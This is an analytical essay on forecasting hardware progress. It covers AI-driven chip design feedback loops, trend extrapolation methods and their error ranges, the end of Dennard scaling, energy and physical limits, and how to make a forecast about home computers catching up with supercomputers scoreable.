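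*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) makes a much bolder prediction about the earliest stage, when engineers choose a chip's architecture. It argues that automated systems could evaluate thousands of candidates in weeks, while a human team needs months or years. Engineers now must guess which programs will be important when the chip is finished, and a shorter design cycle would make that easier. The argument is plausible, but it is not based on a measured reduction in any company's design cycle. Faster exploration would also remove only part of the delay, because the chosen architecture must still go through detailed design, layout and manufacturing.

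### How long each improvement takes to arrive

A one-time improvement in design affects the next generation of chips but does not change the long-run growth rate. If computing power per dollar doubles every 24 months, a layout that makes a chip 10 percent faster is worth about three months of ordinary progress. To shorten the doubling time, AI systems would have to find another such gain in every generation. If each two-year generation improved 2.2-fold instead of twofold, the doubling time would fall to 21 months.

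Improvements also take very different times to reach users.

| Improvement | What has to happen first | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | Testing and installation | Days to months |
| Better circuit or layout | The rest of the design cycle, then manufacturing | Months to a few years |
| Better transistor | Laboratory experiments, trial wafers and often new machines | Several years |
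| More chips | Spare capacity, or new factories and equipment | Months with spare capacity, years without |

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain returns on reinvestment, and his figures also show how much delays matter. In the reactor's final test in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small fraction of these appeared late. With the same multiplication but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if each round of improvement adds 10 percent to computing power, it doubles in about seven months when a round takes one month, but in more than 14 years when a round takes two years.

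*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, describes three possible feedback loops, in which AI systems write better AI software, improve chip technology or help produce more chips. Chip technology here includes both circuits and transistors, although transistors take longer to improve. Software changes are the quickest to put into use, so Davidson and his colleagues expected progress from the two hardware loops to start more gradually. But they thought each loop could drive accelerating progress by itself, and that the hardware loops could eventually become very fast too.

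One estimate is that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, might grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That is 66 to 100 doublings, or 100 to 150 years at one doubling every 18 months. Limits this distant are little help in predicting how fast growth will be in the next few decades. Transistors could stop improving long before then, because the estimate includes gains from software and from making many more chips.

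In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, an AI system starts with the quickest improvements, rewriting its own software or gaining access to more existing computers, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories. In his slowest scenario, faster chips accomplish little more than the previous generation, and Intel has no reason to pay for new factories.

Today, most of the growth in AI computing power seems to come from buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the total grows about 3.3-fold a year. If speed per dollar doubles every two years, better chips contribute a factor of 1.4 and higher spending the remaining 2.3. At that rate, about 70 percent of the total is less than a year old, so a better chip can quickly make up much of the world's AI computing power once factories produce it in large numbers. Getting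 a new chip to that stage takes longer.

### High returns to hardware research

In an earlier report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated that each doubling of the total research effort put into hardware had led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The chip-industry data of Bloom and colleagues give nearly the same figure for transistor counts, which grew 5.1 times as fast as research effort.

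This ratio can be high even though progress keeps getting harder, because the increase in research was small compared with the growth it produced. If AI systems did all hardware research, and research effort rose in proportion to computing power, each doubling of computing power would support far more research than the next doubling required. The feedback would then be well above the threshold for explosive growth.

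Hardware research includes trial wafers and new machines as well as thinking. If this physical work remains necessary, AI systems can provide only part of the effort. Past returns to research may also overstate future returns, because transistors have less room left to shrink than they did in 1971.

A method used by Cunningham and colleagues can roughly estimate how large a role AI would need to play in chip research for hardware progress to sustain itself. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1 percent increase in one input raises total research effort by 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. If computing for AI researchers accounts for 2 percent of a chip company's research spending, halving the price of computing raises research effort by only about 1.4 percent. With a return of 5.1, hardware progress could sustain itself without extra spending once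 that share reached about 20 percent. This calculation ignores delays and assumes that the share stays constant. It also leaves out improvements in the AI systems themselves, which would lower the threshold.

### Present feedback in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress is already strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. Their condition is

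return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They set the return to research at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had roughly tripled each year. They estimated the effect of better algorithms at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and index scores. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

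To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Engineers at Anthropic later reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which would make the feedback a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues considered the fourfold figure very likely too high. Another survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which over the same 16 points would give only 14 to 28 percent of the required strength.

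The economists concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon. The first half of this conclusion is sensitive to the pace of algorithmic progress, which they assumed to be threefold a year. One estimate they cite is tenfold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 percent per point, below their estimate of 9 percent. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown faster than the economists assumed, which would lower the return again. In a METR note (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

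The calculation holds computing power fixed, so it covers only improvements in AI algorithms, not hardware research. A more detailed version of the model lets AI companies spend their growing revenue on more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues did not estimate the strength of this effect from data, and they left the extension to hardware research for future work. The 9 percent figure is therefore not evidence for or against the view that AI will speed up Moore's law.

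### Measuring the interval between generations

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the duration of the development cycle among the quantities that could help distinguish self-amplifying progress from progress that is fast for other reasons. For chips, the most useful publication would be a company's record of when engineers began the specification, sent the finished layout to the factory and shipped the first chips in volume for successive generations of one product line. A steady fall in the months between generations' first volume shipments would show that generations were arriving faster, and the earlier dates would show whether the time saved came from design.

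The record would also need to include how much each generation improved, the number of engineers and the research budget. Otherwise a company could appear to speed up by releasing smaller improvements more often or by hiring more people. Attributing the change to AI would require comparing similar projects with and without AI tools, preferably assigned at random.

Google's list of layouts is a small part of such a record. Goldie and colleagues date the finished designs of the TPU v5e, v5p and Trillium to August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. The interval was 13 months both times, although the number of AI-generated layouts rose from 10 to 25, so there is no sign here that the layout program made new chips arrive sooner. But two intervals are too few to rule out a benefit, especially since v5e and v5p are variants of one generation and Google may plan a new chip for about the same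 time each year.

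## Extrapolating a hardware trend over decades

Nobody has measured the feedback from computers to chip-making well enough to predict growth from its causes, so a long-range forecaster has to extend the past trend. The forecaster fits the trend on a logarithmic scale, measures how much growth varies from year to year, widens the forecast range for later years, allows for a lasting change in the growth rate, and then compares the result with physical and economic limits.

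In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated trends and noted that forecasters don't agree on a best method. A simple method whose past errors are known is therefore a good place to start.

### Fitting the trend and measuring its scatter

Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys rises from 100 to 160, 180, 300, 350 and 560 in successive years. Dividing each figure by the previous one and taking the natural logarithm gives yearly growth of 0.47, 0.12, 0.51, 0.15 and 0.47. The average, 0.345, is the trend growth rate and corresponds to a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.345, or two years. The standard deviation, 0.19, is the yearly scatter, usually written K, and means that a typical year ends above or below its expected value by a factor of about 1.2.

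The average depends only on the first and last figures, because the ones in between cancel out. If the last figure had been 450 instead of 560, the doubling time would have been 2.3 years. An unusually good or bad machine at either end of the data therefore skews the forecast.

Measurement errors make growth look less steady than it is, because an error in one year's figure affects the growth rates both before and after it. If the true scatter in growth rates is 0.2 and each yearly figure is off by a typical 20 percent, the measured scatter will be about 0.35. These errors don't build up over time as real setbacks do, so a forecaster who relies on poor data will forecast too wide a range.

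### Farmer and Lafond's random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this procedure into a forecasting method and calculated how large its errors should be. They studied the cost of a technology, but the same equations work for speed per dollar if the trend rises instead of falling:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of speed per dollar in year t, μ is the trend growth rate, and n_t is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. This model is a random walk with drift. Each year starts from where the previous one ended, so a bad year lowers the values in all later years.

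Extending a straight line drawn through the data assumes that technology returns to the line after a bad year. If the slope is accurate, the uncertainty hardly grows as the forecast extends further into the future. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the latest figure and add the trend growth for each year ahead, which they found gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

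If the shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the forecast error, in logarithms, is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where

- K is the yearly scatter estimated from the data
- m is the number of yearly changes used, one fewer than the number of yearly figures
- τ is the number of years ahead.

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. With a scatter of 0.2 and 30 yearly changes, the estimated growth rate has a standard error of 0.2/√30, or about 0.037, and the forecast repeats this error every year. When a forecast covers more years than the data, error in the trend adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) appears because K is estimated, and with m = 30 it adds only 7 percent to the variance.

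For K = 0.2 and m = 30, the variance ten years ahead is

0.04 × 29/27 × (10 + 100/30) = 0.57

Ten years ahead, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.76, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.76, or about 2.1, in either direction. Fifty years ahead, the variance is 5.73 and the standard deviation is 2.39, which gives a factor of about 11. Roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall within these ranges. A 95 percent range requires squaring the factors, which gives about 4.5 at ten years and 120 at fifty.

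The center of the range is the median, so half of all outcomes are above it. For forecasts decades ahead, the average would be far higher than the median, because a few outcomes with extremely fast growth would raise it.

### Testing the method on old data

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, household goods and computer hardware, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For various dates in the past, they forecast later costs using only the previous six yearly figures, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead.

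The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond represented this by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year. The average θ across the individual histories was about 0.25, but they needed 0.63 to match the forecast errors. The higher value may also reflect changes in the underlying growth rate, which push errors in the same direction for years.

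Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a simple approximation for long forecasts. The variance increases by a factor of

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

which is about 1.9 for θ = 0.63. The table below uses Farmer and Lafond's more precise formula, again with K = 0.2 and m = 30, to show one standard deviation as a factor above or below the median.

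| Years ahead | Independent shocks | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 11 | 18 | 26 |

Even these ranges may be too narrow for computers. All four hardware series in Farmer and Lafond's data had a scatter above 0.2: 0.24 for transistors, 0.29 for laser diodes, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for memory chips. Technologies that improved faster generally improved less steadily. For a series with the same scatter and length as the one for memory chips, one standard deviation of forecast error is a factor of 4 after ten years and about 70 after fifty, even if the shocks are independent.

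The test is also limited because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 improving technologies by looking at their full histories, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Many of the series are short records of chemical prices that end in the early 1970s. Beyond eleven years, there were some signs that progress was slower than predicted, but few series were long enough to test this well. Using the formula to forecast fifty years ahead therefore means extrapolating beyond the period over which it was well tested.

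### Forecasting from production instead of time

Costs might fall because manufacturers gain experience, not simply because time passes. According to Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 45 percent with each doubling, and that of a memory chip by about 38 percent.

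They compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time for 51 of the same technologies. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, even though they used the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. For memory chips, the unexplained yearly scatter was almost the same using production (0.380) as using time (0.383). For hard disks, it was larger using production.

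The two methods give similar results because cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. A bad year for sales hardly changes the total number of units ever made, so a forecaster learns little more from the total than from the date.

Wright's law and a forecast based on time would give different predictions if the growth of production changed. Cumulative production of transistors grew about 79 percent a year in these data. If its logarithmic growth rate halved, the logarithmic rate at which Wright's law predicts costs will fall would also halve, but the forecast based on time would not change. The difference matters over several decades because production cannot keep growing so fast. But Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall. Lower costs also attract buyers, which raises production.

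### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The end of Dennard's scaling rule around 2005 shows how a trend can break. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a National Research Council committee of American computing experts, describes how the rule worked. In a typical new generation, engineers made transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction and lowered their voltage by the same factor. The energy for one switch depends on the circuit's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Capacitance also fell by a factor of 1.4, so the energy per switch fell by 1.4³, or about 2.8. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each switched 1.4 times as often, so the number of switches per second in that area rose by the same factor of 2.8, and the heat from each square millimeter stayed constant.

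This worked only as long as engineers could keep lowering the voltage. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross it even when the transistor is off. This leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volt reduction in the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 volts, a typical value in older chips, to 0.4 would increase leakage roughly 10,000-fold. In the early 2000s, leakage became a significant part of chips' power use, and engineers nearly stopped lowering voltages.

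At constant voltage, the energy for one switch falls only 1.4-fold per generation. If twice as many transistors switch 1.4 times as often, the heat per square millimeter doubles. The fastest processors were already near 130 watts, which the committee considered the limit of air cooling. Chipmakers therefore mostly stopped raising clock speeds and used the additional transistors to put several processors on each chip. But even at a constant clock speed, heat per square millimeter still rises 1.4-fold per generation.

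Chipmakers had also used up another source of speed. In the late 1980s, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays, but by 2003–2004 designers had cut this to between 12 and 25. Doing less work in each cycle thus raised clock speeds roughly fourfold. In a 2014 paper, the chip designer Mark Horowitz calculated that gates had become 100 times faster since the mid-1980s, while the performance of single processors had risen more than 3,000-fold. He traced the growth in heat partly to clock speeds that had risen faster than Dennard's rule allowed. Like the circuit cleverness that Moore saw running out in 1975, shortening the cycle was a temporary contribution that was not visible in the overall trend.

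A purely statistical forecast would have missed this break. Clock speed grew from 740 kilohertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling every 32 months. At that rate it would have reached about 670 gigahertz by 2024, about 110 times the 6.2 gigahertz of that year's fastest desktop processors. With a yearly scatter of 0.2 and θ = 0.63, the forecast's 95 percent range allows an error of only about 25-fold.

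The end of the rise in clock speeds was easier to foresee from the engineering literature than from the data. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online comment, cites a 1995 paper in which Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi gave guidelines for making transistors smaller up to 2004. The paper included a section on why the threshold voltage could not keep falling. A forecaster who asked what the rise in clock speeds depended on could have found the problem ten years before it stopped the trend.

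### Allowing for the next break

Changes in the growth rate of computing have been fairly common. Nordhaus's series has breaks around 1944, in the 1970s and in the mid-1980s, and clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s. These changes went in both directions and affected different measures, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how often growth changes. But someone who forecasts constant growth for fifty years is assuming an unusually stable period.

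A simple way to allow for a break in the trend is to repeat the forecast with a growth rate that changes at the midpoint. If computing speed per dollar doubles every two years in the first half of the period and every four years in the second, the original forecast will be too high by a factor of 2.4 after ten years, 13 after thirty and 76 after fifty. The fifty-year factor is larger than one standard deviation even with θ = 0.63, so a single slowdown can affect the result more than five decades of ordinary year-to-year variation.

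A forecaster can give each case a probability, including a case in which growth speeds up. But widening the range of every case by the full amount for θ = 0.63 would count some breaks in the trend twice, because Farmer and Lafond's data already included technologies whose growth rates changed.

### The energy needed for a computation

Even a rough estimate of a physical limit is useful. A factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so estimating a limit ten times too high makes the predicted date of reaching it 3.3 doubling times too late. That is 6.6 years if the quantity doubles every two years. A hundredfold error moves the date by about 13 years.

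The best-known limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 20 °C this is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that chips would reach the limit in 15 to 60 years if their efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. That is a gap of about 10 to 38 doublings. At the slower rate since 2000, one doubling every 2.7 years, it would take 26 to 103 years to close. The pace of growth thus affects the date at least as much as a large error in the limit.

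Conventional chips will reach other limits before Landauer's. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all modern processors, could become. It considers arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, because shorter numbers need less energy. A reliable transistor must use perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, or heat will flip too many bits. The paper assumes that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules and that each operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. Together, these ranges give a maximum efficiency of between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

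Wires are another obstacle, because their capacitance per centimeter hardly changes as chips shrink. Ho and colleagues estimate that sending one bit across a modern chip takes 600 femtojoules (6 × 10⁻¹³ joules), four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. Better insulation could reduce a wire's capacitance by at most about a factor of four, and shorter connections would also save energy.

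After combining switching, wires and leakage, Ho and colleagues reached a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. This leaves room for 7.6 doublings, which would take until about 2044 at one every 2.7 years. A tenfold error in the estimate would move this date by nine years in either direction. The full range of dates is wide, because their range for transistor switching alone covers a factor of 3,300, or 32 years at the same pace.

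The estimate assumes that circuits will keep losing the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible computing could recover most of that energy. Its circuits discard no information, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to them. No ordinary processor works this way, and chipmakers would have to redesign their hardware thoroughly to use it.

### Size, factories and electricity

Transistors can't shrink much further. Names such as "2-nanometer" no longer refer to any actual dimension, and the gate that controls the current is still more than ten nanometers long in the newest chips. A 12-nanometer gate spans about 22 repeats of silicon's crystal pattern. At around five nanometers, electrons increasingly tunnel through the barrier meant to block them, so the transistor no longer turns off properly. Shrinking a transistor's length and width in proportion as the gate goes from 12 nanometers to 5 would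 fit nearly six times as many into the same area, which is only two and a half doublings. Even if the real limit allowed ten times as many as that, the industry would reach it less than seven years later at Moore's rate of one doubling every two years.

Factory costs may stop the shrinking earlier. In 2011, the National Research Council expected that very few companies would be able to make the most advanced chips because of the light sources needed to print ever smaller patterns, and that only products with huge sales would justify the expense. By the mid-2020s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were competing at the leading edge.

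A new chip factory of this kind costs about $20 billion. According to Rock's law, an old rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If this continued for thirty years, one factory would cost about $3.6 trillion, and even the largest company would struggle to pay for it. If companies could afford ten times as much as a forecaster assumed, they would reach the limit about 13 years later. But economic limits are less firm than physical ones, because engineers can find cheaper methods and governments can pay part of the cost.

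Electricity limits how much computing can be done and how cheap each computation can become. Data centers used roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Suppose a fifth of that went to AI. If AI computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and energy efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, AI would need the world's entire current electricity supply within about six years. Growth in total computing power must therefore slow soon, whatever happens to chip prices.

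Price-performance usually counts only the purchase price, so it leaves out the effect of energy efficiency on cost. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999 and uses up to 575 watts. Five years at full load would use about $2,500 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If speed per dollar of purchase price doubled every two years for thirty years, it would rise about 33,000-fold. But if energy efficiency stopped at Ho and colleagues' 200-fold gain, the full cost of a computation, including electricity, would fall only about 360-fold, because nearly all of it would be electricity. For a home computer that runs at full load for only an hour a day, it would fall about 3,600-fold.

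### Will a new technology take over?

Kurzweil argued that each such limit applies to only one technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he counted five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. As each one approached its limits, he argued, the pressure to find a replacement grew, and a new technology continued the exponential trend. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips by about 2020.

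The history is largely right. The National Research Council also describes the changes from relays to tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, each of which made computing cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. Integrated circuits themselves also changed. By the mid-1980s, older types of chip were producing too much heat, so most processor designers switched to CMOS. Its gates were slower at first, but it cut the energy for a computation more than tenfold. Anyone who had calculated the limits of computing from the older circuits would have been too pessimistic.

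But the committee pointed out that many of the proposed replacements for CMOS also control electrons with an energy barrier. They would face power limits for much the same reason that voltages stopped falling. A replacement has to avoid this problem and compete with a technology that companies have spent decades improving. In earlier changes, the new devices were already working when the old ones ran into problems. Transistors, for example, were invented in 1947, when computers still used vacuum tubes.

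Clock speeds are an even more direct counterexample. When Dennard's rule failed, chipmakers had a strong incentive to find a device that could keep single processors improving at the old rate, but twenty years later they hadn't found one. They turned to parallel processors and to specialized chips, which the committee had recommended as a way to save energy. These kept total computing power growing, especially for AI, but did much less for programs that must run one step at a time. Whether Kurzweil was right about this case depends on whether a forecaster is predicting total computing power or the speed of those programs.

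A few successful replacements are also weak evidence that another will follow. People study the history of computing because it improved so much, and a technology without a successor would attract less attention. Solar panels and nuclear power both came into use in the 1950s. By 2013, the price of solar panels had fallen about 2,300-fold, while nuclear electricity, in Farmer and Lafond's data, had become two or three times as expensive. Demand for cheaper electricity was strong in both cases, but it was not enough to make nuclear power cheaper.

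### What the industry plans

The chip industry's own plans extend about fifteen years ahead. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS in 2016. Ho and colleagues note that its 2022 edition includes forecasts of energy efficiency up to 2037, but they criticize such roadmap forecasts because their methods are not clearly explained and they lack uncertainty ranges.

In the IRDS projections, little ordinary shrinking remains. Between the chip generations of 2022 and 2028, the distance between neighboring gates falls from 48 to 42 nanometers and the distance between the finest wires from 24 to 16. With unchanged layouts, this would fit only 1.7 times as many transistors into the same area in six years, compared with eight times as many under Moore's law. More compact layouts are supposed to provide some of the remaining gains, and in the 2030s chipmakers would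 start stacking transistors in several layers.

Stacking transistors in layers is a step toward the three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil predicted, although it comes more than ten years later than he expected and still uses silicon. Stacking can keep the number of transistors on a chip growing, and it shortens some wires. But it does little to reduce the energy each transistor uses, and the inner layers are harder to cool. Ten layers, each as active as a single layer is today, would produce about ten times as much heat per square millimeter of chip surface.

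Roadmaps can help predict slowdowns as well as progress. The 2009 edition of the ITRS projected that the clock speed of the fastest single processors would no more than double each decade. This was far more accurate than extrapolating the earlier trend, though clock speeds had already stalled by then.

### Ten, thirty and fifty years ahead

The table below starts from a doubling time of two years for speed per dollar of purchase price. The ranges are one standard deviation wide and use K = 0.2, m = 30 and θ = 0.63.

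| Years ahead | Gain if the trend continues | Range | Gain if growth halves at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32-fold | 12 to 88 | 13-fold |
| 30 | 33,000-fold | 3,700 to 290,000 | 2,400-fold |
| 50 | 34 million-fold | 1.3 million to 880 million | 440,000-fold |

For a ten-year forecast, the statistical range is a reasonable guide. Chipmakers already know roughly which transistors they will use, and at the recent pace, energy efficiency would improve about 13-fold, well below the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate is still possible. Such a forecast should be within a factor of three about two-thirds of the time, if its doubling time comes from the right measure. A recent slowdown in that measure should count for more than its average over the past fifty years.

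A thirty-year forecast depends mainly on whether something replaces conventional chips, because on the central estimate their energy efficiency would stop improving after about twenty years. It is therefore better to make two forecasts, one with a successor and one without, and to state the probability of each. Without a successor, hardware may still become cheaper, but for machines that run constantly, a several-hundred-fold improvement in total cost is more realistic than a 33,000-fold one.

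A fifty-year forecast, such as the one the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Jim Gray made in 1997, has to assume that devices not yet built will be practical and cheap. The formula includes no information about such devices, so there is no good reason to believe that the true figure has a two-thirds chance of falling within the range in the table. As long as growth continues, dates can be easier to predict than quantities, because a 26-fold error is only about nine years of progress at a two-year doubling time. But if the growth rate halves after 25 years, a 34 million-fold gain will take 75 years instead of 50, and if conventional chips reach their limits without a successor, that gain may never come.

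## Comparing a personal computer with a government computing facility

Forecasters sometimes say that a home computer will match a national laboratory by a certain year, because a comparison is easier to picture than a number. Such a forecast can be scored only if it specifies which machines it compares and how it measures their speed. A laboratory may run several large machines and replace them every few years, a home computer may cost $500 or $5,000, and both run at different speeds for different kinds of arithmetic. These choices can move the date of a match by decades, and a forecaster who leaves them open can pick the most favorable ones later.

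### Turning the claim into one that can be scored

The following version settles the main choices in advance.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Personal machine | A complete computer on general sale for at most $3,000 in 2026 dollars |
| Facility | El Capitan, the largest computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California |
| Date of the facility's speed | November 2026, when the forecaster makes the claim |
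| Number precision | 64 bits |
| Speed | Sustained, on the Linpack test program |
| Memory and data transfer | Scored separately |
| Target date | End of 2060 |

The price limit matters because a bigger budget buys more speed. *Computer History*, a web page last updated in 2013, sorts computers into classes that cost about $20 million, $200,000 and $2,000. If speed is proportional to price, a $200,000 workstation is 100 times as fast as a $2,000 home computer. If speed also doubles every two years, the workstation could match a given facility about 13 years before the home computer could.

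Engineers rate scientific computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A gigaflops is a billion operations per second, a teraflops a trillion, a petaflops 10¹⁵ and an exaflops 10¹⁸. The best public record of sustained speeds is TOP500 (2026), a list of the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit results. It has appeared twice a year since 1993 and ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers.

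On this list, El Capitan has a peak speed of 2.82 exaflops and sustains 1.81. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, has a peak of 2.74 exaflops but sustains 2.20. Which of them is the largest computer on the list therefore depends on whether they are ranked by peak or sustained speed. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, sustains only 51 percent of its peak. Comparing a home computer's peak speed with Aurora's sustained speed would predict that the home computer will match Aurora almost one doubling too early.

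Sustained speed also depends on the program. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives results for a second test, in which speed depends mostly on how quickly a machine can move data. El Capitan reaches 17.41 petaflops on this test, just under 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Japan's Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed but reaches 16.00 petaflops on the second test.

The measured gain can also differ between memory and speed. Walker (2017), in *Fifty Years of Programming and Moore's Law*, compared his laptop with the computer that served his whole university in 1967. The laptop was 12,000 times as fast by clock rate and 96,000 times as fast with all its processors busy, and it had 250,000 times as much memory. A forecast of a 100,000-fold gain would have been met in memory but not in either measure of speed.

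Even a machine's name may not identify its speed. According to TOP500, BlueGene/L, which led its list for seven editions, doubled in size in June 2005 and again by that November. A forecast should therefore state the facility's speed as a number.

### Estimating a secret facility

Owners take part in the list voluntarily. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China had several exascale-class systems but no longer submitted results. Seven months later, LineShine took first place the first time it was listed. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) mentions that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois is also absent. The top machine on the list may therefore not be the fastest in the world, and intelligence agencies may have unlisted machines as well.

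If a forecast names a secret site, the site's electricity supply can still give a rough upper limit on its computing power. El Capitan sustains 61 gigaflops per watt, and Fugaku, which is several years older, about 15. A site that receives 20 megawatts could therefore sustain about 1.2 exaflops with equipment like El Capitan's, or 0.3 with equipment like Fugaku's. That fourfold range is two doublings, or four years at a two-year doubling time. Cooling would lower both figures. The estimate applies only to general scientific work, because chips built for a single job, such as codebreaking, could do that job much faster than it suggests.

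An assessor can then score the forecast if every value in the range gives the same answer. A home computer with a sustained speed of 2 exaflops would have matched this site, one with 0.1 exaflops probably would not have, and one with 0.6 exaflops would leave the question undecided. The forecaster could more simply name a public machine as a substitute from the start.

### How long catching up takes

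Suppose that a facility is R times as fast as a personal computer and that personal computers double in speed every D years. After t years they are 2^(t/D) times as fast, and they match the facility's original speed when this equals R. The catch-up lag is therefore

years to match = D × log₂ R

| Speed ratio | Doublings needed | D = 1.5 years | D = 2 years | D = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
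| 1 million | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

As with physical limits, the estimated date depends more on the pace of growth than on the exact size of the target. For a ratio of a million, assuming a doubling time of 1.5 years when it is really two shifts the date by ten years, as much as a 32-fold error in the ratio would.

The formula assumes a fixed target. If the facility also keeps improving, with a doubling time of F years, the gap after t years is

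R × 2^(t/F − t/D)

If the facility's doubling time, F, equals the personal computer's, D, the gap stays at R. If F is shorter, the gap widens. The personal computer catches up only if F is longer than D, and this takes log₂ R / (1/D − 1/F) years. For example, if R were a million, D 1.5 years and F two years, a personal computer would match the facility's current power in 30 years, but would take 120 years to catch up with the facility as it improves.

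### ASCI Red and the graphics card

ASCI Red, which Intel built at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico for work on nuclear weapons, was the first computer to pass a teraflops on Linpack. *Computer History* puts its cost at $46 million and its speed in 1997 at 1.34 teraflops. A Gateway home computer of that year cost $2,500 and reached 63 megaflops (millions of operations per second) on the same test. ASCI Red was therefore about 21,000 times as fast and 18,400 times as expensive.

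Nearly all of the gap in speed came from the difference in budget. The Gateway had one 200-megahertz Pentium Pro processor and ASCI Red had thousands of the same type, so the two machines gave similar speed per dollar. In such cases, the ratio of the prices is a good first guess at the ratio of the speeds.

Closing a 21,000-fold gap takes 14.4 doublings, so a forecaster in 1997 who assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months would have expected personal computers to match the facility in about 22 years. The Gateway could exceed 150 megaflops with carefully optimized code, and using that figure would have made the expected date about two years earlier.

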